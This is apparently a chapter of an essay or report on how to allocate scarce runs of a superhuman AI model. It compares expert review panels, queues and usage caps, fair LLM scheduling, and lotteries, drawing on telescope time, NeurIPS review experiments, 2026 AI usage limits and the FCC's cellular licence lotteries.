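Scientists have much experience with rationing expensive machines by merit. The Hubble Space Telescope can make only a fraction of the observations that astronomers would like, and they pay nothing for time on it. About once a year, the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore invites proposals. Applicants explain what they want to observe, why, and how many of the telescope's orbits they need. Panels of astronomers grade the proposals in their own field, set aside the weakest, then meet to discuss and rank the rest. They approve proposals from the top of the ranking until the available orbits run out. The institute's director makes the final decision and normally follows the panels. Winners may keep their data private for some months before the institute releases it to everyone.

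The director can also award up to about a tenth of Hubble's time without going through the annual round. In 1995 the director, Robert Williams, used this time to point the telescope for ten days at a patch of sky that looked almost empty, though some eminent colleagues expected it to show little. The picture, known as the Hubble Deep Field, contained about 3,000 galaxies and became one of the telescope's most important observations. A director with some discretion can thus support an idea that a panel might find too risky, though people tend to remember the successful gambles more than the failures.

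Panels that award supercomputer time have to judge both the quality of the science and the applicant's ability to use the machine. INCITE, a programme of the US Department of Energy, allocates more than half the time on the department's most powerful computers for open science. Outside scientists assess each project's merit, while specialists from the computing centres check that the applicant's software can run efficiently on many processors at once. Researchers pay nothing if they will publish their results, but must pay the full cost if they want to keep them secret.

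Both practices would suit AI runs. Under the department's terms, the malaria institute would get its run free, while the hedge fund would have to pay for secrecy. To check readiness, a panel could ask the applicant to show in a small trial that a few agents make progress before it commits thousands. OpenAI learned from the Euler question in a similar way. A panel could require such a trial for outsiders' questions too, although on some problems the agents may show no progress until they are close to a solution.

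### Hiding applicants' names

Reviewers may favour people they know, or people who resemble earlier winners. Neill Reid of the Space Telescope Science Institute examined eleven rounds of Hubble proposals in *Gender-Correlated Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014). In every round, proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women. The gap in any single round was small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap in the same direction in all eleven.

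In 2018 the institute began hiding applicants' identities from the panels. Applicants had to write about their own earlier work as if it were someone else's, and an observer sat in on each discussion to stop reviewers from guessing who had written a proposal. The panels saw the names only after ranking the proposals, and then checked that each team could do the work.

In that first anonymous round, the panels approved 12 of 138 proposals led by women (8.7%) and 28 of 351 led by men (8.0%). These figures alone prove little, because one fewer approval would have given women the same success rate as men. The longer record is more convincing. In *Dual-Anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (2020), Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk compared many years of Hubble reviews and found that male reviewers rated women's proposals lower than men's before the change, but not significantly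 lower afterwards. Proposals were not randomly assigned to anonymous or named review, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the difference.

Hiding names would be harder with the six applicants in the shared example, because a request to find weak points in a rival country's networks would almost certainly come from a defence ministry. A panel also has good reasons to want some facts about an applicant, such as whether it will publish the answer. But anonymity could work well among similar applicants, such as fifty university laboratories that each want a run on a different disease. A famous name is also most likely to sway a panel when the applicants are similar.

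### How often two panels disagree

Even an impartial panel may judge badly. One test is to give the same applications to two panels and count how often they disagree. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice with submitted papers.

In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Most of the agreement was about rejections, because each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 39%. The reviewers therefore did considerably better than chance, but were still much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

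The organisers repeated the test in 2021 with a tenth of that year's submissions. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. Roughly half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun its review. Their analysis also suggested that a more selective conference would choose more arbitrarily. This matters for superhuman AI because a developer with a few runs and hundreds of applicants would have to be far more selective than NeurIPS.

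Disagreement between the committees doesn't show which one was right. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the first experiment, got closer to an answer in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) by following the papers for seven years. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they probably reflect it to some extent.

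A panel awarding runs would have a harder job in one respect, because it would be judging proposals rather than finished work. Reviewers of proposals for telescope time also disagree often. Ferdinando Patat analysed about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory in *Peer Review Under Review* (2018). When one reviewer placed a proposal in the top quarter, another did the same only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Patat estimated that two panels of six reviewers would agree on about 55% of the top quarter before discussion. Averaging several opinions helps, but luck still has a large effect on which proposals rank highest.

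A panel in the shared example reaches the best possible total of 18 if it judges benefit correctly and picks the malaria institute and the drug company. If it overrates the watchdog a little and underrates the drug company, it picks the institute and the watchdog and still gets 16. Choosing wrongly between applicants of similar merit loses little benefit. The NeurIPS results are therefore more alarming when one answer would be worth a hundred times as much as the others than when the good applications are about equally good, because reviewers are weakest at telling the best applications from the merely good ones.

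A panel can lose more by using the wrong criterion than by applying the right one badly. For example, a panel of scientists might rank the proposals by scientific interest, as telescope panels do, and choose the malaria institute and the mathematician, for a total of 13. This could happen even if every panelist were careful and unbiased, and hiding the applicants' names would not prevent it.

Another drawback of expert panels is the time teams spend applying. In *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015), a survey of American astronomers and psychologists, Ted and Courtney von Hippel found that lead authors spent an average of 116 hours on a research grant proposal and their co-authors together spent another 55. If a hundred teams each spent that long applying for one run, they would spend 17,100 hours in total, more than eight years of one person's working time, and 99 of the teams would get no run.

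## Queues, waiting lists and usage limits

Under first come, first served, the developer serves applicants in the order they ask, so nobody has to write or judge a long proposal. A waiting list follows the same order but, unlike a line, lets applicants do other things until their turn comes. A usage cap limits how much each account can use in a set period. Someone who reaches the cap has to wait for the period to end, even if nobody else wants the chips.

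With priority tiers, the developer sells places nearer the front of the queue at fixed prices. Harris and colleagues note that most major AI providers have two or three such tiers and serve requests in the more expensive ones first when traffic is heavy. Customers pay to join a faster queue but still wait their turn within it.

Suppose the mathematician in the shared example applies first, followed by the hedge fund, the budget watchdog, the defence ministry, the drug company and the malaria institute. The mathematician and the fund get the two runs, and the total benefit is 4. Any other pair would have produced more, and the reverse order would have produced 18. The institute may have applied last only because its board met late in the month.

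If the developer keeps a waiting list and nobody else applies, all six get their runs within three months. The order still matters because some need their results sooner than others. The mathematician could have waited for years, but the vaccine design now arrives two months late, and the watchdog's check may appear after the legislature has voted on the budget. If six new applicants turn up every month, the list grows by four a month. After a year, a new applicant would have 48 others ahead and wait two years.

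### How AI companies limited use in 2026

From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic (2026) doubled Claude's usage limits outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. On 27 March, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the company had also tightened limits during those busy hours. People on the free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their five-hour allowance faster, although their weekly allowance stayed the same.

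After days of complaints, an Anthropic employee explained the change on X and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Pro subscribers were affected most, while only about 2% of people on the most expensive plan would notice a difference. Scientific American reported that some of the heaviest users said they had reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes.

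The peak limit also inconvenienced people more in some places than in others. Someone in California could avoid it by starting work at 11 a.m., but in London the busy hours covered most of the afternoon, and in Tokyo they ran from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m.

Anthropic kept a peak-hour limit on Claude Code, its programming tool, until it obtained more chips through a deal with SpaceX. Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) reported on 6 May that Dario Amodei had presented the deal as a way to raise subscribers' limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the new capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power caused the March restriction.

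A week later the company raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, which Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) described as a limited-time offer. In late August it announced a "permanent" increase of 25% from 14 September. Because the 50% increase would end the same day, subscribers' limits would fall by 17%. The blogger Reece (2026) had to read the notice several times before realising that it was bad news.

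By late 2026 most of Anthropic's paid plans had a five-hour usage cap and a weekly one. The five-hour cap resets five hours after the user's first message, and the weekly cap resets at a fixed time. Anthropic may change either one "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users". Everyone on a plan gets the same allowance, so a cap works much like an equal share that people cannot save or sell.

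People who reach a cap can pay for more usage instead of waiting. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100 monthly plan with five times Pro's usage and priority access to new models. The $200 Ultra plan has no five-hour cap once Anthropic has verified the account, though newer accounts may keep the cap for a time, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Subscribers who reach a limit can also continue at the per-token rates developers pay, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

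OpenAI set daily limits for its Plus subscribers and added a $100 plan, and Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Some heavy users rearranged their working days around peak hours and reset times. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that the companies would rather limit use than raise prices, so that everybody gets to try the product, but he expected higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually.

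### Why a busy queue is slow

Hassin and Haviv, in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, give the basic formula for a queue with one server, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time:

average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose a server can complete ten requests an hour. If nine arrive in an average hour, each spends an average of 1/(10 − 9) = 1 hour in the system, including about six minutes of processing. If demand grows by a tenth, to 9.9 requests an hour, the average time rises tenfold, to 1/(10 − 9.9) = 10 hours.

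A line forms even when a server can handle the average load, because requests come in bunches and the server cannot save idle time for the next rush. If it can handle ten requests an hour and an average of nine arrive, it is idle 10% of the time and can clear a backlog fairly quickly. At 9.9 requests an hour, it is idle only 1% of the time, so backlogs last much longer. At ten or more, the line keeps growing until people give up. A developer that has paid billions for chips wants to keep them busy, and doing so causes long waits.

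In this model, changing the order in which requests are served affects who waits but not the average wait, provided that the order ignores how long each request will take. The average is the same whether the server picks requests at random or takes the newest first.

*The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that people join queues too readily, because they weigh their own wait against their own benefit and ignore the delay they cause others. Waits would be shorter if more people stayed away when the line was long.

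Suppose the same server receives an average of ten requests an hour. Each answer is worth $10 to the person who wants it, and each hour of waiting costs that person $10. A request takes six minutes on average, so each place in the line adds $1 to the cost of waiting. A person who would be tenth breaks even and joins, so the line can grow to ten, counting the person at the front. By Naor's formula, users then gain a total of about $41 an hour, net of waiting costs. If nobody joined the line once it had four people, the total gain would rise to $60 an hour, even though a fifth of users would leave without an answer instead of one in eleven.

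Naor's remedy is a toll, which at $6 would limit the line to four people. But the toll collector would receive $48 of the $60, leaving users with $12, much less than they got from the overcrowded free queue. The toll therefore makes users better off only if the collector returns the money or spends it for their benefit. A collector who kept the money would charge $8, which would bring in the most revenue in this example and limit the line to two people.

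The provider could instead close the line whenever four people were in it, which Naor also considered, and users would keep the whole $60. This works well if all requests are equally valuable, as Naor assumed for simplicity. When requests differ, closing the line turns away whoever comes at a busy moment, including people with urgent needs, while a toll turns away those who can or will pay least.

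### Whom waiting favours

Many people see waiting as fairer than paying because everyone has 24 hours in a day. Nichols, Smolensky and Tideman made the economic case for waiting in *Discrimination by Waiting Time in Merit Goods* (1971). A three-hour wait costs someone who earns $15 an hour $45 in lost wages, and someone who earns $100 an hour $300. A government could therefore use a queue to favour low earners without checking anyone's income. Nichols and colleagues accepted that queues are inefficient, but argued that queues may still be desirable because "time is more equally distributed than money" (quoted in Ooghe, *Markets, Queues, and Taxes*, 2019).

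Yoram Barzel raised two problems in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974). One is that waiting uses up the value of what people are waiting for. *Queuing Lines and Lists*, a set of course notes from Clemson University, explains that the line for a free good grows until the last person's time in it is worth as much as the good's market price. If a concert ticket would sell for $60 and everyone earns $20 an hour, people will wait three hours. That time is worth the same $60, but nobody receives it, whereas a seller would receive the money.

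Barzel also showed that free goods need not reach the poor. The value of the time people lose by waiting rises roughly in proportion to their income, which discourages richer people from queuing. But if demand for the good rises strongly enough with income, they will fill the line anyway. That could easily happen with superhuman AI, since people with businesses and investments have more profitable questions to ask.

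The poor may still prefer a queue to a market. Ooghe notes that Barzel studied who ends up with the good, whereas Sah and Polterovich later studied how well off people are overall and found that queues are better for the poor. Ooghe argues that a government should redistribute through taxes instead. In Ooghe's basic model, a government with well-designed taxes never gains by adding a queue, because the wasted time always outweighs the help with redistribution. But the model assumes that goods benefit only their buyers, so it applies poorly to a vaccine design that the whole world could use.

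With a waiting list, people lose little time but get the good later. Lindsay and Feigenbaum's *Rationing by Waiting Lists* (1984) assumes that the good loses value as time passes, so people sign up only if it will still be worth more than the trouble of joining when they get it. If the hedge fund's $50 million forecast lost half its value every week, it would be worth about $3 million after four weeks and almost nothing after a year. A long list would therefore drive away the fund and keep the mathematician, but it would also drive away a hospital that needs an answer during an epidemic.

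Adding chips can put more people on a waiting list even as it shortens their wait, because a shorter wait attracts people who had stayed away. The number of people waiting is therefore a poor measure of how severe a shortage is.

Paid priority weakens the advantage that waiting gives to the poor. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) compares a single free line with one that adds a paid fast lane. Suppose everyone waits four hours in the free line, and the provider then opens a fast lane with a one-hour wait for $20. Anyone who doesn't pay now waits six hours.

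If a free line takes four hours, opening a fast lane that takes one hour and costs $20 might lengthen the free line to six hours. Someone who values an hour at $10 gains, because the total cost of getting served falls from $40 to $30. Someone who values an hour at $2 stays in the free line and loses, because the cost rises from $8 to $12. Someone who values an hour at $5 used to face a cost of $20 and must now choose between $30 in the free line and $25 in the fast lane. That person pays for the fast lane but would rather it had never opened, so strong sales of priority access do not prove that customers like the system.

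The hedge fund in the shared example could end up in the same position. It was second in line for a free run. If the developer sells priority for $35 million and the ministry buys it, the fund drops to third and must also pay $35 million to keep its run. The total benefit rises from 4 to 5.

Corvalan assumes capacity is fixed. If the provider spent the fees on more chips, the free line might get shorter. Another safeguard is to stop the fast lane from taking capacity from the slow one. Clark and Kim (2007) propose two outlets, a cheap one with a long wait and an expensive one with quick service, with stock divided between them in proportion to the numbers of low and high earners. Both groups would then get the same amount on average, and within each group the people who wanted the good most would get more. By contrast, an AI provider that always serves its highest-paying customers first leaves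 free users only the remaining capacity.

### When software does the waiting

An AI agent can hold a place in line for weeks with almost no time or effort from its owner. A longer line then deters only people whose answers lose value with delay. Low earners lose their advantage because nobody gives up working time to wait, and the allocator can no longer tell who wants a run badly enough to wait for it. The waste that Barzel described also disappears, at least in its original form.

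Agents may also lack some of the manners people show in queues. *A Market for Time* (2003) reports a field experiment in which people in line could earn up to $10 for letting a stranger cut in. More of them agreed when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. They may have seen a high offer as a sign that the stranger was in real need. An agent told to make money would presumably accept every payment.

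If the developer opens applications at a fixed time, a thousand agents can apply in the same second, and the first come, first served rule turns into a race. Applicants have a reason to pay for faster software and for servers close to the developer's own. The hedge fund could spend millions of dollars to apply a millisecond earlier and still make a profit, but the developer would still have only two runs to give out.

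Settlers in Oklahoma competed in much the same way for free land. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 claims and finds that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier. The extra effort created no more land. A developer can avoid such a race by treating all requests from the same month as simultaneous, but then needs another rule to choose among them.

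The other way to get ahead is to hold more places in line. If each account may submit one request, somebody with 100 accounts gets 100 places, just as they would get 100 tickets in a lottery. Subscription fees only partly deter this, because a subscription can provide tokens worth far more than its price, and a heavy user who reaches the cap may find a second subscription good value.

Identity checks would make this harder. Anthropic already runs such checks. Its listed reasons for banning accounts afterwards include being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location, but do not specifically mention duplicate accounts. Checks should work better for whole runs, because a developer can investigate a few hundred organisations more thoroughly than millions of individuals. The developer would still have to decide whether a bank's five subsidiaries count as one applicant.

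### Fair scheduling between users

Serving requests in order of arrival also favours people who send many requests from a single account. If one user sends 100 requests and another then sends ten, the second user waits for all 100. The provider could limit each user to a few requests a minute, but then someone who reached the limit at night might have to wait while chips sat idle.

In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024), Sheng and colleagues proposed a better method for language models, the Virtual Token Counter, which records how much service each user has received. Whenever the server has room, it takes the next request from the user with the lowest count. It then adds to that user's count for every token the model reads or writes, weighting written tokens more heavily because they take more computing. The count goes up while the model is writing because the length of an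 answer isn't known in advance.

With this method, the server would alternate between the two users if their requests were equally long. The second user would have all ten answers after the server had completed about 20 requests. The first user would then have the whole server again, so no capacity would sit idle. If the second user's requests each needed twice as much computing, the server would handle two of the first user's requests for every one of the second's.

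A user who returns after a long absence would have a very low count and could take over the server for hours. To prevent this, the server raises the returning user's count to the lowest count among users already waiting. Sheng and colleagues proved that while two users continuously have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long they compete.

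The general idea comes from computer networks, where engineers in the 1980s stopped heavy senders from crowding out others by giving each sender a separate queue and taking data from each in turn. Sheng and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, and others have since dealt with some of the practical problems.

A server that keeps switching between users may have to delete stored text that it could have reused. In *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025), Cao and colleagues let the server keep handling requests that share text until a user has used up a quota. Their system completed up to 2.87 times as much work as the original counter. Some applications also need far more tokens than others to do an ordinary job. In *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024), Khan and colleagues adjust the counts for the type of application, limit users only when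 the system is overloaded, and try not to cut anyone off in the middle of a task.

All these methods count accounts rather than people, so someone with ten accounts still gets ten shares. They also ignore what the requests are for. Their purpose matters little when a server handles thousands of small requests an hour and everyone gets an answer fairly soon, but a great deal when there are only two runs a month.

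At the start of the shared example, all six applicants would have a count of zero, so the developer would have no basis for choosing among them. From the second month on, it would serve those who had not yet had a run. If everybody applied every month, each applicant would get one run every three months, and the average benefit would be about 10.7 a month, the same as with equal budgets of points. With points, however, applicants can save up for a month when a run matters more to them. If the counter rises after an absence, the malaria institute would gain nothing by skipping a month when it had no good question to ask.

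## Lotteries

When a thousand requests arrive in the same second, a developer can draw lots to choose among them. In an equal lottery, every applicant has the same chance. In a weighted lottery, some applicants have a better chance, perhaps because they need access more or have lost earlier draws. In a threshold lottery, the developer first turns away everyone who fails a test, then holds an equal lottery among the rest.

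A draw takes seconds, but outsiders need a way to check it, because an allocator that draws in private could choose its friends and claim they were picked at random. The allocator can publish a numbered list of applicants in advance and then pick the winners with a number nobody controls, such as the result of a national lottery.

### OpenAI's draw for academic seats

OpenAI held a threshold lottery in August 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) had announced free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Applicants had to work at a degree-granting university or college with a high level of research activity, prove their affiliation, and describe their current research and what they wanted the AI for. Each could invite up to four colleagues from the same institution, who also had to prove their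 affiliation and counted towards the total.

Each seat gave one person access to ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, along with higher usage limits and training for researchers.

Twelve days after the launch, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waitlist and announced that it would fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. Those not chosen could enter later rounds. If all 65,000 people were eligible, each had about a 15% chance of getting a seat in the first round. The real chance was probably higher, because some applicants must have failed the checks and some teams presumably named fewer than four colleagues.

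A draw suited the programme, since OpenAI had said its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". But some researchers may not have needed to win the draw, because access was already available at a few institutions when the programme opened, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris.

In November OpenAI replaced the lottery with a first-come, first-served system. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* doubled the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants from 23 November. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round could reach 150,000 people. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the change after feedback from researchers, and that 20,000 people in 33 countries had joined by then.

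The new round has stricter eligibility rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in one of seven broad fields, all in science, engineering or mathematics. Access lasts up to 12 months, and collaborators who join late get only the time that remains.

The 50,000 grants on offer are almost four times the number of first-wave applications, so there may be enough for everyone who qualifies. The order of applications would then hardly matter. If there are too few grants, the new first-come, first-served rule will favour whoever can apply on the first morning.

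OpenAI also made each seat smaller by offering new grants with the Plus plan instead of Pro, because most people in the pilot would have stayed within Plus limits. If it had offered Plus seats in August, it could perhaps have admitted many more people and avoided a draw. A lottery makes most sense when the allocator can't give everyone a smaller prize.

OpenAI could also have used the August draw to measure how access affects research, by comparing the later work of winners and losers, who differed only by luck. Instead it reported participants' own estimates that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. EconoTimes notes that these estimates involved no comparison group. Economists did make such a comparison after Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to decide who could apply for a limited number of places in its public health insurance. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*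 (Finkelstein et al., 2012) found that winning led people to use more health care and left them with less medical debt.

### Broome and Stone on why a draw is fair

John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) gives the best-known defence of lotteries. It starts from the idea that some reasons for giving a person a good are claims, meaning that others owe it to that person. A sick patient may have a claim to medicine. If a proof would please mathematicians everywhere, that is a reason to give a mathematician computing time to look for it, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes the mathematician that time.

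Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equally strong claims to a cake, each should get half. If one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, that person should get two-thirds.

An indivisible good, such as a run of the AI, cannot be shared equally. Whoever gets the run has their claim fully satisfied, and everyone else gets nothing. But the allocator can still divide the chance of getting it. Broome regards an equal chance as a substitute for an equal share. It is less fair than an equal share but fairer than simply picking someone.

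Broome's theory of fairness concerns how people fare relative to one another. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this theory, giving nothing to any of the candidates with equal claims is perfectly fair. A developer that left its chips idle would therefore treat such applicants more fairly than one that held a lottery. Broome can still recommend the lottery, because fairness is only one consideration and running the chips benefits someone.

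One objection to lotteries is that a losing ticket is worthless, since a family that loses the draw for a run is no closer to a diagnosis than a family that never had a chance. Piller denies that a lottery partly satisfies every candidate's claim, and holds that it matters because the allocator treats equal claims equally. That is a more modest benefit, but the losing family can at least see that nobody ranked its child below another.

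The political theorist Peter Stone gives a different defense of lotteries in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). People who choose between applicants may act on good reasons or on bad ones, such as friendship, prejudice or a bribe. A lottery excludes both kinds of reason. That is a loss when there are still good reasons to prefer some applicants to others. When there are none left, only bad reasons could influence the choice, and a lottery prevents that.

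Suppose two hospitals have equal claims to one run of the model, and the developer gives it to the one that comes first alphabetically. Broome and Stone would both recommend tossing a coin instead, Broome because the second hospital's patients never had a chance, and Stone because the alphabet is no reason to prefer either hospital.

### When one applicant needs the run far more

Suppose two patients need the only available run of the AI. One will die this month unless it identifies her disease, while the other wants to know which cream would clear up a rash sooner. An equal lottery would leave the first patient with a 50% chance of dying. Broome can reject this lottery because the patients' claims are unequal, which makes equal chances unfair. Stone can reject it because the first patient's need is an excellent reason to serve her, and a draw would ignore that reason.

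Broome's theory leads instead to a weighted lottery, in which each claimant's relative chance of winning should match the relative strength of the claim (*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, 2016). If the dying patient's claim is 99 times as strong, she gets a 99% chance. But the allocator would still let her die one time in a hundred when it could have saved her for certain.

Broome can avoid this by saying that saving her life outweighs the unfairness of skipping the lottery. That gives the right answer, but it implies that the patient with the rash was treated somewhat unfairly. Stone's account is more natural here because it implies that this patient has no complaint.

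Weighted draws look better when claims are close. Suppose patients with one rare disease have a claim of strength 6, patients with another have a claim of strength 5, and both groups apply each month for the only available run until their disease has a treatment. If the allocator always serves the stronger claim, the second group must wait until the first has finished, which could take years. With a weighted draw, the second group wins 5 months in 11 on average. Stone's reasoning supports this less, because even a small difference in need is a good reason to favor the first group, and the draw would often override it.

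The weights in a weighted lottery are hard to set in practice. Hardly anyone could say whether a claim has a strength of 5 or 6, and applicants have a reason to push the number up. Critics including James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood have rejected weighted lotteries for indivisible goods altogether. An allocator that distrusts its numbers could act only on large differences in need, serving a dying patient at once and drawing lots among cases it can't rank.

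Stone's argument also depends on who does the ranking. If a developer says that its largest customer has the greatest need, other applicants have reason to distrust its judgment and may prefer an equal draw, even though a draw ignores some real differences between them.

### The flood of applications for cellular licences

In the 1980s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used lotteries to give away valuable licences to run mobile telephone networks. Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Spectrum Users*, counts more than 1,400 of these licences, two in each of 734 local markets.

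The FCC first held hearings to compare applicants on points such as how much of the area their networks would cover. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that the process cost applicants several hundred thousand dollars by some estimates and often took more than a year. One company submitted 240 cartons of binders. People involved recalled the FCC awarding some markets based on a difference of a single transmitter site. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for Congress by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, observes that beyond some point the "public interest" standard gave no way to choose between claims of equal merit. Broome and Stone would both recommend a draw in this situation.

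In 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for markets outside the 30 largest. It allowed each citizen one entry per market and required entrants to show that they had the money and skill to build a network. On paper, this was a threshold lottery. Some FCC lotteries were also weighted. The Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*, which argued for auctions, describes how the FCC dismissed unqualified applicants and then adjusted the odds in favour of minorities and other preferred groups.

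Hearings for markets 61 to 90 had attracted more than 550 applications. The next 30 markets, the first for which people applied knowing that there would be a lottery, attracted more than 5,100. By 1986 a single round attracted over 37,000, and Hazlett puts the total at nearly 400,000. Firms known as application mills made this possible by copying the same engineering plans and financial documents for thousands of customers, so anyone could buy the paperwork needed to pass the test.

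Winners included a plumber, an accountant and a welder, none of whom intended to build a network. They could sell their licences to telephone companies, sometimes for tens of millions of dollars. Applicants also formed coalitions, in which the winner kept a majority stake and hundreds of others might share the rest. Companies that wanted to build networks could not count on getting a licence, and some gave up because they could not plan.

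Applications flood in because an entry can be worth more than it costs to file. Suppose a licence will sell for $20 million, filing costs $1,000, and 5,000 people have entered. Each entry is worth $4,000 on average, so more people should enter. Entering remains worthwhile until there are 20,000 entrants, who together have spent $20 million on paperwork to win a $20 million licence. Hazlett cites an estimate that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the cellular lotteries, or $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the 400,000 applications.

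In May 1985 the FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, asked for permission to hold auctions, writing that many applicants "viewed this lottery as a sweepstakes". Congress agreed only in 1993. The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten paging licences in five days, and by January 1997 winning bids across all auctions had passed $20 billion. The FCC later reported that awarding a licence had taken an average of 720 days by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction. The comparison is rough, because the FCC was promoting its auctions at the time and the licences differed.

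The auctions also had problems. The FCC reserved one for small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities, and let winners pay in instalments. Bazelon and colleagues report that two bidders defaulted immediately and that another, which owed the government $1.3 billion, soon sought bankruptcy protection.

This history is strong evidence against lotteries with free resale, but weaker evidence for auctioning AI runs. A telephone company could charge its customers for calls, so a high bid was a reasonable sign that it would provide a service people wanted. A malaria institute cannot charge everyone who benefits from a published vaccine design, so it might bid little for a run that would help many people.

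### Duplicate entries and hired entrants

An AI developer that gave away runs by lottery would face the same two kinds of abuse, each with a different remedy. One person may enter many times, and people may enter who have no use for a run.

Suppose the hedge fund in the shared example creates 14 shell companies and enters 15 times, while the other five applicants enter once each. The fund's chance of winning at least one of the two runs rises from 33% to 95%, and the malaria institute's chance falls to 10%. A run is worth $50 million to the fund, so the extra entries are worth about $31 million, far more than the cost of registering the companies. If all the others copied the fund, everyone's chance would return to roughly a third, and the applicants would have gained nothing for their registration fees.

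To prevent one party from entering a lottery several times, the developer has to find out who owns and pays for each applicant. Even a modest prize can tempt people to enter twice. In OpenAI's draw, five colleagues could each have applied and named the other four. At 15% per application, their chance of winning at least once would have been more than half. OpenAI could prevent this by treating applications with overlapping names as one.

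Identity checks would not have stopped the plumber and the welder, who entered because they could sell what they won and were presumably real people making one permitted entry each. If winners in the shared example could also sell, the fund and the ministry would pay $30 million or more for any run they had not won, and the total benefit would fall back to the auction's 5. People with no question to ask would also have a reason to enter, because even with 400,000 entrants and two runs, a ticket would be worth about $150.

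A ban on transfers removes that reason, but, as with vouchers, the fund could still pay a winner to submit the fund's question. A developer can detect this more easily than the FCC could, because it can see what the system is working on. It can require applicants to state their question before the draw and let winners run only that question. It can also require winners to publish the answer, which would deter the fund.

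A winner's plans may change between the draw and the run, and under a strict ban the run could go to waste. The winner should be able to return it so that the developer can draw again. A deposit that winners lose if they neither use nor return the run would discourage casual entries, but it would have to be small because the mathematician has only $10,000.

### Drawing two winners from six

If the developer in the shared example can enforce a limit of one entry per applicant and a ban on resale, every applicant has a one-in-three chance of access, and all fifteen possible pairs are equally likely. The expected benefit is a third of 32, or about 10.7, which is more than twice what the auction produces at the original bids. Thirteen of the fifteen pairs produce more benefit than the auction's pair, and only one produces less.

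The lottery looks good here largely because the bids are a poor guide to benefit. An equal draw has only a one-in-fifteen chance of selecting the best pair, worth 18, while a well-informed panel would choose it every time. Even the panel that ranked proposals by scientific interest chose a pair worth 13.

A weighted draw has a higher expected benefit than an equal one if the allocator knows the scores. The applicants' scores total 32 and there are two runs, so each point can carry a one-in-sixteen chance of a run. The malaria institute then wins 62.5% of the time and the hedge fund about 6%, and the expected benefit is 14.1. But an allocator that knew the scores could pick the best pair and get 18. It would accept the lower figure only if it agreed with Broome that weaker claims deserve some chance, or if it doubted its own scores.

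A threshold draw needs less information. If the developer admits only applicants who will make their results public, counting a patent as publication, the fund and the ministry are excluded. The remaining four each have an equal chance, and the expected benefit is 13.5 without anyone scoring the applicants. If a panel can also tell that the mathematician's run would do less good than the other three, and excludes it, the expected benefit rises to 16, two points below the best possible result. The panel doesn't have to rank the three finalists, the task on which reviewers disagree most.

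Some research funders already award grants this way. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by drawing at random from the proposals that pass a review. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (2020) and found that 63% accepted random selection for these grants, but only 40% favoured it for other kinds. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. A threshold draw may therefore save applicants little time unless the test is as short as OpenAI's.

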